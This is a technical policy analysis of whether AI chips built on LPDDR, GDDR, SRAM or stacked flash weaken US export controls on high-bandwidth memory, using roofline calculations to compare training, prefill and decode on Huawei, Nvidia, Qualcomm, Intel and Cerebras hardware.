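# Does memory other than HBM weaken HBM controls as a way to govern frontier AI?

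## HBM and why governments try to control it

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside the processor in most leading AI chips and supplies it with data. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. The United States has restricted HBM sales to China since December 2024, under a Commerce Department rule (Federal Register, 2024). The reasoning is that a country short of HBM cannot build enough good AI chips to train or run frontier models, the most capable models of the day. But chips can also use other kinds of memory, some of which Chinese companies already make well. The restriction weakens to the extent that AI work can move to such chips, or that better software reduces the memory a model needs.

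### HBM and its alternatives

The two most important measures of a memory are its capacity, which is the amount of data it can hold, and its bandwidth, which is the amount of data the chip can read from it or write to it each second. A memory can have a lot of one and little of the other. An AI chip needs a lot of capacity to hold the model, and a lot of bandwidth to get the model's numbers to the processor fast enough to keep it busy.

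HBM gets its bandwidth from the way manufacturers assemble it. They etch holes through dies (single pieces of chip silicon) of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers and phones. They then grind the dies thin and bond eight, twelve or more of them on top of a base die, which handles traffic with the processor. Metal in the holes, called through-silicon vias, carries power and signals up and down the stack. A packaging company, usually Taiwan's TSMC, mounts several stacks next to the processor on an interposer, a thin layer of wiring denser than a circuit board can carry. Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025), in *Scaling the Memory Wall*, count over a thousand wires between the processor and a single stack of HBM3E, the generation before the newest, HBM4. With so many wires, the total bandwidth is very high even if each wire runs at a modest speed.

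All this is expensive. The vias take up room, so SK Hynix's older DDR4 memory stores 85% more data per square millimetre than its HBM3 does. Bonding errors also compound. If each bond succeeds 99% of the time, about 92% of stacks with eight bonds work, and about 89% of stacks with twelve.

The main alternatives to HBM are also types of DRAM. LPDDR, a low-power DRAM developed for phones, offers large capacity at low cost but less bandwidth than HBM. GDDR, the DRAM in graphics cards, is faster per chip than LPDDR but limited in capacity. Some designers are working on custom stacked DRAM, which sits directly above or below the processor instead of beside it. This can exceed HBM's bandwidth, but the combined stack is hard to cool.

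SRAM is very fast memory built into the processor itself, but its capacity is very small. Ma and Patterson (2026) write in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that Cerebras and Groq both designed chips around SRAM alone, then had to add external DRAM when language models became too large for it. Stacked flash, or high-bandwidth flash, applies HBM's stacking to flash, the kind of memory that stores files. It holds about ten times as much as HBM and streams data out about as fast. However, it wears out with repeated writing and is slow to begin each read, so a chip that uses it still needs some DRAM.

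Ma and Patterson's ballpark figures show how far capacity and bandwidth come apart. The last column divides one by the other.

| Memory | Capacity | Bandwidth | Time to read all of it once |
|---|---|---|---|
| One HBM4 stack | 48 GB | 1,638 GB/s | 0.03 s |
| One LPDDR5 module | 16 GB | 51 GB/s | 0.3 s |
| One DDR5 server module | 64 GB | 51 GB/s | 1.3 s |
| One stack of high-bandwidth flash | 512 GB | 1,638 GB/s (reading) | 0.3 s |

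Some HBM4 is faster than the table's figure; Micron advertises over 2,800 GB/s per stack. Even at the table's figure, a designer would need 32 of the LPDDR5 modules to match the bandwidth of one HBM4 stack. Those modules would hold over ten times as much data and draw a bit more than twice the power. The designer would also have to fit all the modules' connections along the edge of the processor, where space is scarce.

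### Training and running a model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the rules for calculating with them. It reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text and other data. The training software feeds in many passages at once, compares the model's predictions with the real text, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Since the text already exists, the processor can work on all the tokens in each passage in parallel.

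Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards. The model generates outputs, called rollouts, which a program or another model scores. The training software then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Generating rollouts is inference (running a trained model), which Patel and colleagues describe as a huge part of reinforcement learning.

Inference has two stages. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once. Ma and Patterson liken this to training because, in both, the processor handles many tokens in parallel and its own speed is often the limit.

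In decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time. For each token, the processor has to fetch the weights it needs from memory again, along with the KV cache, the stored record of earlier tokens. The speed at which memory can supply this data therefore tends to limit how fast the model can write.

### What makes an input a chokepoint

A chokepoint is an input that few suppliers make, that is hard to replace, and whose denial limits the activity that depends on it. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) made the general case for governing AI through its hardware in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They found computing power easier to govern than AI developers' other inputs, such as data, algorithms and talent, for four reasons. Large AI projects need big data centres, which outsiders can detect. A supplier can refuse to deliver hardware, whereas anybody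 can copy a published algorithm. Officials can count chips and measure their performance. And a few companies dominate key steps of production, where newcomers struggle to enter and capacity grows slowly.

That argument is about whole chips and the buildings that house them. HBM fits parts of it better than others.

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all HBM. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) puts their share of HBM wafer production at 97%, and *High Bandwidth Memory* (Freed, Pilz and colleagues, 2026) traces the manufacturing to a handful of facilities in East Asia. According to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026), SK Hynix had 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18% (the sum exceeds 100% because of rounding). The same three companies also took 87% of revenue from all DRAM, so concentration alone does not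 set HBM apart. The difference is that the wider market includes a sizeable Chinese supplier, CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, which had 10% of DRAM revenue, up from 4% a year earlier.

Memory makers produce HBM separately from the processor, and the two are joined only during packaging. A government can therefore withhold HBM even from a country that designs and manufactures its own processors. A ban on finished chips alone would still let that country buy HBM and package it with those processors.

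Controls on HBM withhold a component that accounts for much of an AI chip's cost. AI Frontiers puts HBM at half the production cost. A later estimate, in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), is that HBM rose from about half of the four leading US chip designers' component spending in early 2024 to around two-thirds by late 2025. Those designers were free to use other memory, so their continued spending on HBM suggests the alternatives suited them worse. A designer without that choice might still get by with something else.

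HBM supply is also easy, in principle, to convert into a number of AI chips, because each chip design uses a fixed number of stacks. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses eight, so the roughly 13 million Samsung stacks that Chinese companies reportedly bought before the restriction took effect would be enough for about 1.6 million chips.

HBM shipments are harder to detect than large data centres, which satellites can spot, because a crate of memory stacks looks like any other freight. Popa (2026), in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, relays a Reuters report that Chinese firms have been buying HBM through unofficial channels, where it can cost several times more. That premium suggests the restriction has made HBM scarce in China without cutting off supply.

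The remaining question is whether HBM is hard to replace. One of the two ways to replace it is for China to make its own. Popa reports that only 20% to 30% of the HBM3E chips CXMT makes are usable, against around 70% at SK Hynix, and that CXMT planned to begin limited production by the end of 2026. An estimate in The Investor, a Korean business outlet, puts CXMT three to five years behind the leaders, who have moved on to HBM4. As of late November 2026, no Chinese maker had HBM in volume (Downing 2026, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*).

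The other way is to build AI chips around a different memory, such as LPDDR, where China's position is stronger than in HBM. A phone-industry source told Yicai that CXMT's LPDDR5X has caught up with its foreign rivals on published specifications (*CXMT's USD4.3 Billion IPO Could Be Star Market's Second-Largest*, 2026). A Chinese designer who can make do with LPDDR therefore has a domestic supplier.

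### What a control might limit

People who argue about whether HBM controls work often have different outcomes in mind. A control might limit how many AI chips a country can make, how large a training run it can do, or how much inference it can run.

Chip output is the most direct of these. A chip needs a processor, memory and packaging, and a shortage of HBM reduces output only where HBM is the scarcest of the three. Epoch AI found that packaging was the main bottleneck worldwide in late 2024 and early 2025, that HBM has been the main one since, and that the HBM shortage is likely to last through 2027. Because chips differ, analysts often count them in H100-equivalents, which express a chip's computing power as a multiple of that of one Nvidia H100, a widely used chip from 2022. The unit doesn't account for memory, so two countries with the same total may be able to do rather different things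 with their chips.

The largest training run depends on how many chips a country can bring together for one job, and for how long. Inference depends on the whole stock, including chips scattered over many sites. Suppose a country has a million AI chips and uses 300,000 to train its biggest model and 700,000 to serve users. If a control halves the stock, the country can keep its training run at full size and cut inference to 200,000 chips, so a control meant to limit training reduces only inference. Now suppose the country builds half a million chips with slower memory that are adequate for serving users but useless for training. Inference returns to 700,000 chips, and the country can also move some of its HBM chips from inference to training.

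Inference is also harder to police. Individual copies of a model run on relatively little hardware, which Sastry and colleagues argue makes it extremely difficult to find every computer running one. An HBM control might reduce a country's total inference but still leave plenty of hardware for any particular use that worries the government imposing the control.

### Measuring the effect

A control's absolute effect is the reduction in the restricted party's own capability, and its relative effect is the change in the gap between that party and unrestricted ones. The two can differ a good deal. According to Epoch AI's figures, the four US designers took nearly all the HBM supply in the second half of 2025, after the restriction closed the Chinese market. When a stack that would have gone into a Chinese chip goes into an American one, the gap widens by more than China's loss. Software that halves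 the memory every model needs restores much of the restricted party's absolute capability but may leave the gap about where it was.

Which effect matters depends on what the control is for. Jake Sullivan, then US national security advisor, said in September 2022 that the country needed "as large a lead as possible" in technologies like AI, as CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* recounts. That aim is relative to what other countries can do. A government that fears a specific capability, such as help with designing a pathogen, has an absolute aim, because a wide lead helps little once the other side has that capability.

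The substitution penalty is the cost of a task on the best available non-HBM hardware divided by its cost on HBM hardware. A penalty of 1 means HBM makes no difference to cost, while a penalty of 3 means a fixed budget buys a third as much work without HBM.

The penalty varies by task and can fall below 1. *A Hardware Evaluation Framework for Large Language Model Inference* (2023) simulated a design with larger, slower memory that handled more requests together, and found 3.41 times the performance per dollar, which implies a penalty of about 0.3. The simulation covered inference where total output mattered more than response speed, so the result does not carry over to training or to users who need quick replies.

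The penalty also depends on prices. In mid-2026, HBM was selling for nearly the same price as conventional DRAM, according to TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026*, so avoiding HBM saved less money. Ma and Patterson expect HBM to resume getting more expensive relative to conventional DRAM over the long term.

### The two positions

One position is that HBM controls still limit frontier training. Every major AI chip maker uses HBM, including Huawei, and The Next Platform's *US Curbs HBM Exports To China* describes HBM as largely limiting the supply of AI processors. China cannot yet make HBM in volume, and the shortage has affected prices. Popa reports that in September 2026 Huawei and three other Chinese chip companies raised prices by 20% to 50% as memory costs rose. A frontier training run needs tens of thousands of chips working together, so even a moderate penalty per chip adds up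 to far more processors, electricity and money. Reinforcement learning also adds a great deal of text generation to training.

On this view, software that saves memory does not offset the restrictions, because everyone can adopt it. Patel and colleagues observe that developers who gain memory soon fill it with larger models and longer contexts, so a country with plentiful HBM will use the same savings to build a better model. The controls also do not have to be complete, because delay may be enough in a race. When the rule came out, Wang argued in *Export Controls and HBM* that such controls cannot stop Chinese firms altogether but do push them onto slower and costlier paths.

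The opposing view is that cheap inference and more efficient software undo the controls. A developer trains a model once and runs it billions of times, and most of what a country gains from AI, commercially or militarily, comes from running it. Inference can be split into many separate jobs that don't need a giant cluster, and where users can wait, slower memory with more capacity may work well. China can make that memory itself. Geopolitical Monitor's *US Export Controls and China's Good Enough AI Stack* argues that domestic chips, workable networking and open-source software can together be good enough for serious use, though it grants that training on them still looks more fragile than inference.

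On this view, training also comes within reach. Much of reinforcement learning is inference, so hardware that can generate rollouts cheaply helps to train better models as well as to serve them. Serving user requests on chips with other memory also frees HBM chips for pretraining, and each software improvement lets a country do more with the HBM it already has.

Both positions tend to assume that inference moves easily to slower memory and that training does not. Bandwidth alone does not support this assumption, because decode, the stage of inference that generates tokens, needs more bandwidth per calculation than pretraining does.

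## How memory speed and size limit an AI chip

When a chip trains or runs a model, it moves numbers in from memory and calculates with them, and whichever takes longer limits the chip's speed. The roofline model, a formula from 2009, expresses this as an upper limit on speed. One can use it to calculate when slower memory slows a chip down, and by how much.

### The roofline rule

*All About Rooflines*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's 2025 online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, estimates a program's running time from the time spent calculating and the time spent moving data. Calculation time is the number of operations (additions and multiplications) divided by the processor's peak speed. Data-movement time is the number of bytes moved divided by the memory bandwidth. A good program fetches the next data while it is still working on the last, so its total time is close to the longer of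 the two. A program that can't overlap them at all takes the sum of the two, which is at most twice the longer time.

Dividing the number of operations by the longer time gives the rule that Williams, Waterman and Patterson set out in *Roofline* (2009):

attainable speed = the smaller of (peak compute) and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

Arithmetic intensity is the number of calculations a task does for each byte it moves from memory. On a graph, attainable speed climbs with intensity until it reaches the processor's peak and then runs flat, like a roof. The corner of the roof is the break-even intensity:

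break-even intensity = peak compute ÷ memory bandwidth

A task below this figure is memory-bound, which means the processor spends part of its time waiting for data. A task above it is compute-bound, and faster memory would not speed it up.

Williams and colleagues illustrated the rule with two AMD processors that fit the same socket and so had the same memory bandwidth. The newer one could do just over four times as many operations per second, which raised the break-even point from 1.0 to 4.4 operations per byte. A program that did less than one operation per byte would run no faster on the newer processor.

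### One processor with two memories

Huawei's Ascend 950PR and 950DT chips have the same processor but different memory. According to Xu's Huawei keynote speech, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (2025), the processor does 1 PFLOPS (a thousand trillion operations per second) in FP8, a format that stores each number in one byte. Epoch AI lists the 950PR with 128 GB of memory at 1.6 TB/s and the 950DT with 144 GB at 4 TB/s. Huawei calls both memories HBM, but Epoch AI thinks the 950PR's is closer to LPDDR.

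Dividing compute by bandwidth, the 950PR breaks even at 625 operations per byte and the 950DT at 250. The rule then gives these top speeds, in trillions of operations per second:

| Operations per byte | 950PR | 950DT | Advantage of the 950DT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.2 | 8 | 2.5 times |
| 100 | 160 | 400 | 2.5 times |
| 250 | 400 | 1,000 | 2.5 times |
| 400 | 640 | 1,000 | 1.6 times |
| 625 or more | 1,000 | 1,000 | none |

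The slower memory therefore slows the 950PR by a factor of 2.5 at worst and not at all at best, depending on the job's arithmetic intensity.

### How many tokens share each read

Most of the work in a language model is multiplying tokens by large tables of weights. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. If a weight occupies one byte and the chip reads it once for a whole group of tokens, intensity is about twice the number of tokens in the group. To keep its processor busy, the 950PR must use each weight it reads for about 313 tokens, and the 950DT for about 125.

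This calculation ignores the tokens' own data, which the chip also has to move. Including that data raises the threshold only slightly for large tables. For a table of 8,192 by 8,192 weights, the 950PR's threshold rises from 313 tokens to about 338.

The number format has little effect on the threshold. Two-byte weights halve the intensity compared with one-byte weights, but processors also tend to run half as fast on two-byte numbers, so the effects roughly cancel. How To Scale Your Model puts the threshold on Google's TPU v5e at 240 tokens with two-byte numbers and 243 with one-byte numbers.

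The tokens can come from one text or from many. A single prompt of 2,000 tokens is enough to reach the threshold for either Huawei chip, because prefill uses each weight 2,000 times per read. Pretraining exceeds it by more. *How To Scale Your Model* gives an example with 512 passages of 4,096 tokens each, spread over 128 chips, or about 16,000 tokens per chip.

Decode for a single user has a very low intensity, about 2, because each weight read serves only one token. At that intensity, the 950PR can use at most 0.3% of its processor's computing power and the 950DT 0.8%. Huawei accordingly markets the 950PR for prefill and the 950DT for decode and training.

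### Speed for a single user

With the processor nearly idle, reading time sets the limit for single-user decode:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ (bytes of weights read + bytes of KV cache read)

A model with 70 billion weights of one byte each takes up 70 GB. At 1.6 TB/s, the 950PR can read those weights about 23 times a second, so it can generate at most 23 tokens a second, ignoring the KV cache. The limit is 57 at the 950DT's 4 TB/s and 114 at 8 TB/s, the bandwidth of Nvidia's B300. On the 950PR, each token takes 44 milliseconds of reading and 0.14 milliseconds of calculating. A 10 GB KV cache would lower the 950PR's limit from 23 tokens a second to 20.

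Twenty-three tokens a second is faster than most people read, so a chatbot would be usable at that speed. The speed is more of a problem for reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering. If a model generates 10,000 tokens of reasoning first, the user would wait over seven minutes on the 950PR and about a minute and a half on a chip with 8 TB/s of memory bandwidth.

Real chips fall short of these limits, and the faster ones may fall further short. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports measurements of single-user decode on four Nvidia chips, with models of 7 to 8 billion weights. The L4 achieved about 81% of its peak memory bandwidth of 300 GB/s, while the H100 achieved 27% of its 3,350 GB/s. The H100 therefore delivered data less than four times as fast as the L4, although its peak bandwidth is 11 times as high. Those models are small, and the gap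 might be narrower with larger ones. Still, comparing peak bandwidths could easily overstate how much speed a single user loses with slower memory.

### Serving many users at once

A company serving a model can raise the intensity of decode by batching, or generating one token for each of many users in the same step. If 313 users are waiting, the 950PR can use each weight it reads for 313 tokens, just as in prefill.

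Batching helps less with the KV cache because each user has a separate one (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, *MegaScale-Infer*, 2025). A chip serving twice as many users has twice as much cache to read. In simulations of a model with 7 billion weights in *MLSYSIM* (2026), decode levelled off near 10 operations per byte however large the batch became, far below the H100's break-even point. That level depends on the size of each user's cache relative to the model.

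The caches also have to fit in memory. After loading the 70-billion-weight model, the 950PR has 58 GB left, or about 185 MB for each of 313 users. If the model has 80 layers and stores 2,048 one-byte numbers per layer for every token, which is typical for a model of this kind, 185 MB holds a conversation of about 1,100 tokens. Even then, the chip would have to read 58 GB of cache along with the 70 GB of weights at every step, and intensity would reach only a little over half the break-even figure. The 950DT has room for about 3,600 tokens for each of the 125 users it needs.

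Model designers can change how many operations a chip does for each byte of cache. *GQLA* (Meng and Pan, 2026) gives this ratio for attention, the step in which a model uses information from earlier tokens. With two-byte numbers, standard attention does about 1 operation per byte in decode. Latent attention, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek uses, compresses the cache and does more calculation with each remaining byte, about 242 operations.

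Latent attention in its compact form reads less data but needs more calculation, which suits some chips better than others. The break-even point for two-byte numbers is 295 calculations per byte on Nvidia's H800 but only 31 on its H20-3e, which has a much weaker processor and faster memory. The compact form therefore suits the H800 well but overloads the H20-3e's processor. Meng and Pan built a variant that can also run in an expanded form, which reads more data and calculates less. In their single-chip tests, the compact form was faster on the H800 and the expanded form was faster on the H20-3e. A developer limited to slow memory would want to use spare processing capacity to reduce the amount of data read.

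### Mixture-of-experts models

The token counts so far apply to models in which every token uses every weight. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which split much of the network into separate blocks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. As a result, fewer tokens share each expert's weights.

If a model has 256 experts and each token goes to 8, an expert receives on average 1/32 of the tokens. For each expert on a 950PR to receive 313 tokens, the system has to process about 10,000 together. With the 950DT's memory, it needs about 4,000. Pretraining batches contain millions of tokens, so this requirement makes little difference in pretraining. In prefill, one very long prompt or a few ordinary ones supply enough tokens. In decode, each user contributes one token per step, so an operator using 950PRs needs about 10,000 simultaneous users, with the experts spread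 over enough chips to hold every user's cache.

Zhu and colleagues, most of whom work at ByteDance, give a smaller example. Nvidia's A100 must process 156 tokens for each weight it reads to reach peak speed. Mixtral 8x22B, an open model, sends each token to 2 of its 8 experts, so a batch of 156 tokens gives each expert an average of 39, and the processor runs the experts at no more than 25% of peak. They add that operators often cannot fix this by enlarging the batch, because users would wait longer and the KV caches would run out of memory.

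It is less clear how far real services are from the threshold. In *LatentMoE*, Elango, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied a model with 128 experts on Nvidia's GB200, using four-bit numbers. They put the threshold at 1,418 tokens per expert and say that services with quick replies typically process a few hundred, which would make them heavily memory-bound. However, their formula counts a full byte for each four-bit weight. Counting half a byte lowers the threshold to about 434, and a few hundred tokens is not far below that.

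An average also hides how unevenly tokens are spread across experts. According to *Sieve* (2026), a large share of the expert calculations in recent models stays memory-bound even in large batches, because the less popular experts receive so few tokens. But *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025) points out that latent attention shrinks the cache, leaving room for much larger batches, which bring the experts closer to break-even.

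For a single user, a mixture-of-experts model can run faster on slow memory than a model of the same size that uses all its weights for every token. Mixtral 8x22B has about 141 billion weights but uses only about 39 billion per token. At one byte per weight, memory running at 1.6 TB/s could supply up to 41 tokens a second, compared with 11 if the model used all its weights. The memory must still hold all 141 GB, and one 950PR has only 128 GB.

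### Why a weaker processor needs less bandwidth

Break-even intensity is the ratio of processor speed to memory speed, so it can be low because the memory is fast or because the processor is slow. Huawei's chips have much weaker processors than Nvidia's, which makes them easier to keep supplied with data. The comparison below uses FP4, a four-bit format in which the Huawei processor does 2 PFLOPS.

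| Chip | Peak compute at FP4 | Memory bandwidth | Break-even, operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei 950DT | 2 PFLOPS | 4 TB/s | 500 |
| Huawei 950PR | 2 PFLOPS | 1.6 TB/s | 1,250 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 10 PFLOPS | 8 TB/s | 1,250 |
| Nvidia B300 | 13.5 PFLOPS | 8 TB/s | about 1,690 |

Relative to its processing speed, the 950PR has as much memory bandwidth as the GB200 and more than the B300. Some jobs that leave a B300 partly idle because data arrives too slowly would keep a 950PR fully busy.

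Even a fully busy 950PR is slow compared with a B300. It would take 6,750 of them to match 1,000 B300s on a compute-bound job and 5,000 on a memory-bound job. The 950PR is therefore closer to the B300 in decode, which needs a lot of bandwidth, than in prefill, which Huawei built it for. With the 950DT's faster memory, the memory-bound job would take only 2,000 chips, but the compute-bound job would still take 6,750. These figures are based on peak performance and assume the work divides perfectly among the chips.

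The same pattern holds per dollar. Epoch AI assumes prices of about $20,000 for the 950DT and $40,000 for the B300. At those prices, the B300 provides about 3.4 times as much compute per dollar as the 950DT, but the same bandwidth per dollar.

A country whose chipmakers cannot produce powerful processors therefore loses less per chip from slow memory than Nvidia's customers would. It also needs several times as many chips.

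Nvidia's chips are becoming harder to supply with data. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that computing speed on 16-bit numbers doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth doubled every 3.29 to 3.41 years. At those rates, the break-even intensity doubles about every two and a half years, so jobs that were compute-bound on one generation of chips can become memory-bound on a later one, even with HBM.

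### Capacity, links, latency and energy

The roofline rule assumes that the model fits in memory, but large models often don't fit on one chip. Holding a model with a trillion one-byte weights takes eight 950PRs, however little bandwidth the job requires. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) describes this as a forced purchase of compute, since a buyer who only wants the memory also has to pay for the processors attached to it. It argues that all but the largest-scale customers would do better with chips that have less compute, more memory capacity and deliberately lower bandwidth. LPDDR would suit such a design.

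When a model is spread over several chips, the links between them can also limit its speed. The same rule applies, with link bandwidth in place of memory bandwidth. Elango and colleagues calculated that when the experts in their example have enough tokens to be compute-bound, sending tokens between chips takes about nine times as long as the computation. Faster memory would help little in that case.

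A weaker processor is easier to keep busy here too. Xu says the Ascend 950 chips have 2 TB/s of link bandwidth. With that figure, the same formula gives a ratio between 0.8 and 1.6, down from nine, depending on whether the 2 TB/s counts traffic in one direction or both.

Links also have latency, a delay before any data arrives. Kozyrakis (2025) concluded in *Efficient LLM Inference* that chips sharing a model have to synchronise within about a microsecond to avoid wasting their memory bandwidth. Xu claims 2.1 microseconds for Huawei's large systems. The delay matters more when the service has to generate tokens faster. If five 950PRs with a combined bandwidth of 8 TB/s share the 70-billion-weight model, and synchronise twice in each of 80 layers, they pause 160 times per token. At the latency Xu claims, the pauses total about 0.3 milliseconds, which adds about 4% to the nearly 9 milliseconds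 needed to read the weights. A service aiming for 2,000 tokens a second has only half a millisecond per token, and the same pauses would take up two-thirds of it.

The remaining factor not yet covered is energy. By Ma and Patterson's rough figures, supplying 8 TB/s would take about 195 watts with HBM4 and 470 with LPDDR5. The difference matters most in decode, because a watt used for bandwidth there produces more tokens than a watt used for arithmetic, according to *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (2026). At the 950PR's 1.6 TB/s, the gap is only about 55 watts per chip, and it should be even smaller in prefill, where the memory can often run below its top speed.

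## Running AI models on memory other than HBM

Several companies now sell or plan AI chips without HBM, nearly all of them for inference. What a designer loses by leaving HBM out depends on the replacement. Besides capacity and bandwidth, the comparison by Ma and Patterson covers power and the way each memory reads data:

| Memory | Power | Bandwidth per watt | Capacity per watt | Delay before a read | Smallest read |
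|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One HBM4 stack | 40 W | 41 GB/s | 1 GB | 10–100 ns | 32 bytes |
| One LPDDR5 module | 3 W | 17 GB/s | 5 GB | 10–100 ns | 64 bytes |
| One DDR5 server module | 12 W | 4 GB/s | 5 GB | 10–100 ns | 64 bytes |
| One stack of high-bandwidth flash | under 80 W | over 20 GB/s | over 6 GB | thousands of ns | 4,096 bytes |
| One ordinary flash card | 50 W | 0.1 GB/s | 82 GB | tens of thousands of ns | 4,096 bytes |

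LPDDR5 holds about five times as much data per watt as HBM4 but delivers less than half the bandwidth per watt. It therefore suits jobs that store a lot of data and read only a little of it at a time.

### LPDDR

Intel's Crescent Island is a graphics processor for inference. Intel (2026) describes it as a 350-watt, air-cooled card with up to 480 GB of LPDDR5X, a faster version of LPDDR5, but does not give its bandwidth. TechSpot, citing leaks, puts the bandwidth at 684 GB/s, although the bus width and speed in the same leaks multiply to about 856 GB/s. Either figure is about a tenth of the B300's 8 TB/s.

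At 684 GB/s, Intel's Crescent Island card would take 0.7 seconds to read its full 480 GB of memory once. A model that filled the card and used every weight for every token would generate fewer than two tokens a second. A mixture-of-experts model of the same size that used a twentieth of its weights per token could reach about 28 tokens a second. According to TweakTown's *Intel 'Crescent Island' GPUs set to have up to 480 GB LPDDR5X* (2026), the reference version has only 160 GB, and Intel planned to send customers samples in the second half of 2026 and launch the card in 2027.

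Designers can get much more bandwidth from LPDDR by connecting more of it in parallel. Qualcomm's AI200 card has 768 GB of LPDDR, according to a press release on WebWire, *Qualcomm and Cirrascale Collaborate to Advance Next-Generation, Energy-Efficient AI Inference*. *Inference‑first architecture built for hyperscale*, also from Qualcomm, lists 414 TB/s for a full rack. Qualcomm's figures for its next model imply 56 cards to a rack, which would give each AI200 card about 7.4 TB/s, close to the B300's bandwidth. Qualcomm's older LPDDR card, the Cloud AI 100 Ultra, has 548 GB/s.

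The AI200 still trails Nvidia's newest hardware in memory bandwidth. Each Rubin GPU has 288 GB of HBM4 at 22 TB/s, according to 3DTested, and Nvidia puts 72 of them in a rack. The AI200 rack has about a quarter of that rack's bandwidth but nearly twice its capacity (38.6 TB against 20.7 TB). An operator could use it to hold very large models or long conversations, but would struggle to reply quickly to many users at once.

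As of 17 November 2026, selected customers could evaluate the AI200 through Cirrascale, a cloud company. *Qualcomm plans China-specific data center chips* (James, 2026) reports that Qualcomm also plans versions for China that stay under US export thresholds. Chinese buyers, however, face pressure to choose Huawei or Cambricon instead. If Qualcomm's sales to China go ahead, China could import HBM-free accelerators as well as make them.

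LPDDR can also replace just part of a system's HBM. In *Micron and Qualcomm chase memory differently*, Peddie describes a server that keeps the busiest KV caches in HBM, less busy ones in LPDDR and idle ones in storage. Between a user's messages, a conversation's cache takes up space but needs almost no bandwidth. Micron sells a 256 GB LPDDR server module that can hold caches moved out of HBM.

### GDDR

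GDDR is fast because it runs each wire faster than LPDDR does, which uses more energy per bit. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, on sale since 2025, has 96 GB of GDDR7 with a bandwidth of about 1.8 TB/s. That is twice the capacity of one HBM4 stack and a little more bandwidth, but an HBM accelerator has several stacks.

These proportions suit prefill, and Nvidia designed a chip for it, the Rubin CPX. Glenn K. Lockwood lists it with 128 GB of GDDR7 and 30 PFLOPS in Nvidia's four-bit format, which is 20% more compute than the standard Rubin with HBM. The chip has a bandwidth of about 2 TB/s, so by the roofline rule it would need at most 3,750 tokens per read to keep its processor busy. A prompt containing a long document or a body of code easily exceeds that.

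*Another Giant Leap* (Patel, Nishball and Chen, 2025) ranked the CPX announcement second in significance only to Nvidia's March 2024 launch of its 72-GPU rack. Six months after the announcement, the chip was missing from Nvidia's keynote (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia removes Rubin CPX accelerators from its roadmap*, 2026). Ian Buck, an Nvidia vice-president, told a press session that Nvidia had left the chip out because it wanted to concentrate on faster decode that year, using technology from the chip company Groq (transcript in Tom's Hardware, *GTC 2026*, 2026). He still thought the CPX was a good idea, possibly for the next generation, but considered ordinary GPUs sufficient for prefill in the meantime.

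The cancellation is weak evidence against prefill on GDDR, because Nvidia's customers can buy HBM chips and use them for everything. A buyer short of HBM has more reason to want a separate prefill chip, since it would free the buyer's HBM chips for other work.

### SRAM

SRAM is fast because data travels only a short distance and many parts of the chip can read at once. Groq's LP30 chip has 150 TB/s of bandwidth, nearly seven times that of a Rubin GPU, but only 512 MB of memory. Cerebras makes a single chip out of almost an entire silicon wafer, but its SRAM holds less data than a single HBM4 stack. Cerebras' *The GPU Is Being Split in Half* (2026) reports that the chip has 44 GB of SRAM and 21,000 TB/s of bandwidth, about 2,600 times the B300's.

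Large models therefore need many SRAM chips. At half a byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights fills 12 Cerebras wafers, not counting KV caches. The LP30 doesn't support four-bit arithmetic, so at one byte per weight, the same model needs about 2,000 LP30s, or eight racks of 256.

In January 2026, Ma and Patterson judged that designs relying on SRAM alone were insufficient. Four months later, Cerebras (2026) reported running Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model with a trillion weights, at 981 tokens a second. Cerebras stores the weights in four-bit form across several wafers and passes intermediate results from one wafer to the next. VentureBeat notes that the company had long tried to counter a perception that its chips could handle only small and medium-sized models.

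Customers are paying for the speed. Cerebras's revenue from cloud and other services rose 265% in a year to $142 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026). Hardware sales fell and the company made a loss, much of it from stock-based pay. Its shares jumped in November on a deal with Microsoft, Wheatley reported in *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock* (2026).

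So SRAM's small capacity does not rule out large models if the operator can pay for enough chips, but cost is a stronger objection. Buck said that LP30s alone could run a trillion-weight model at 1,000 tokens a second, but that it would take dozens of racks once the chips also had to hold every user's cache, and the economics "just don't work". Activant Capital's *Speed was a niche, now it's strategic* (2026), an investment firm's opinion piece, makes a similar case against Cerebras. Google can link 1,152 of its TPU 8i chips and pool 331.8 TB of HBM. A trillion-weight model takes up 0.3% of that, leaving nearly all of it for the caches of a huge number of simultaneous users.

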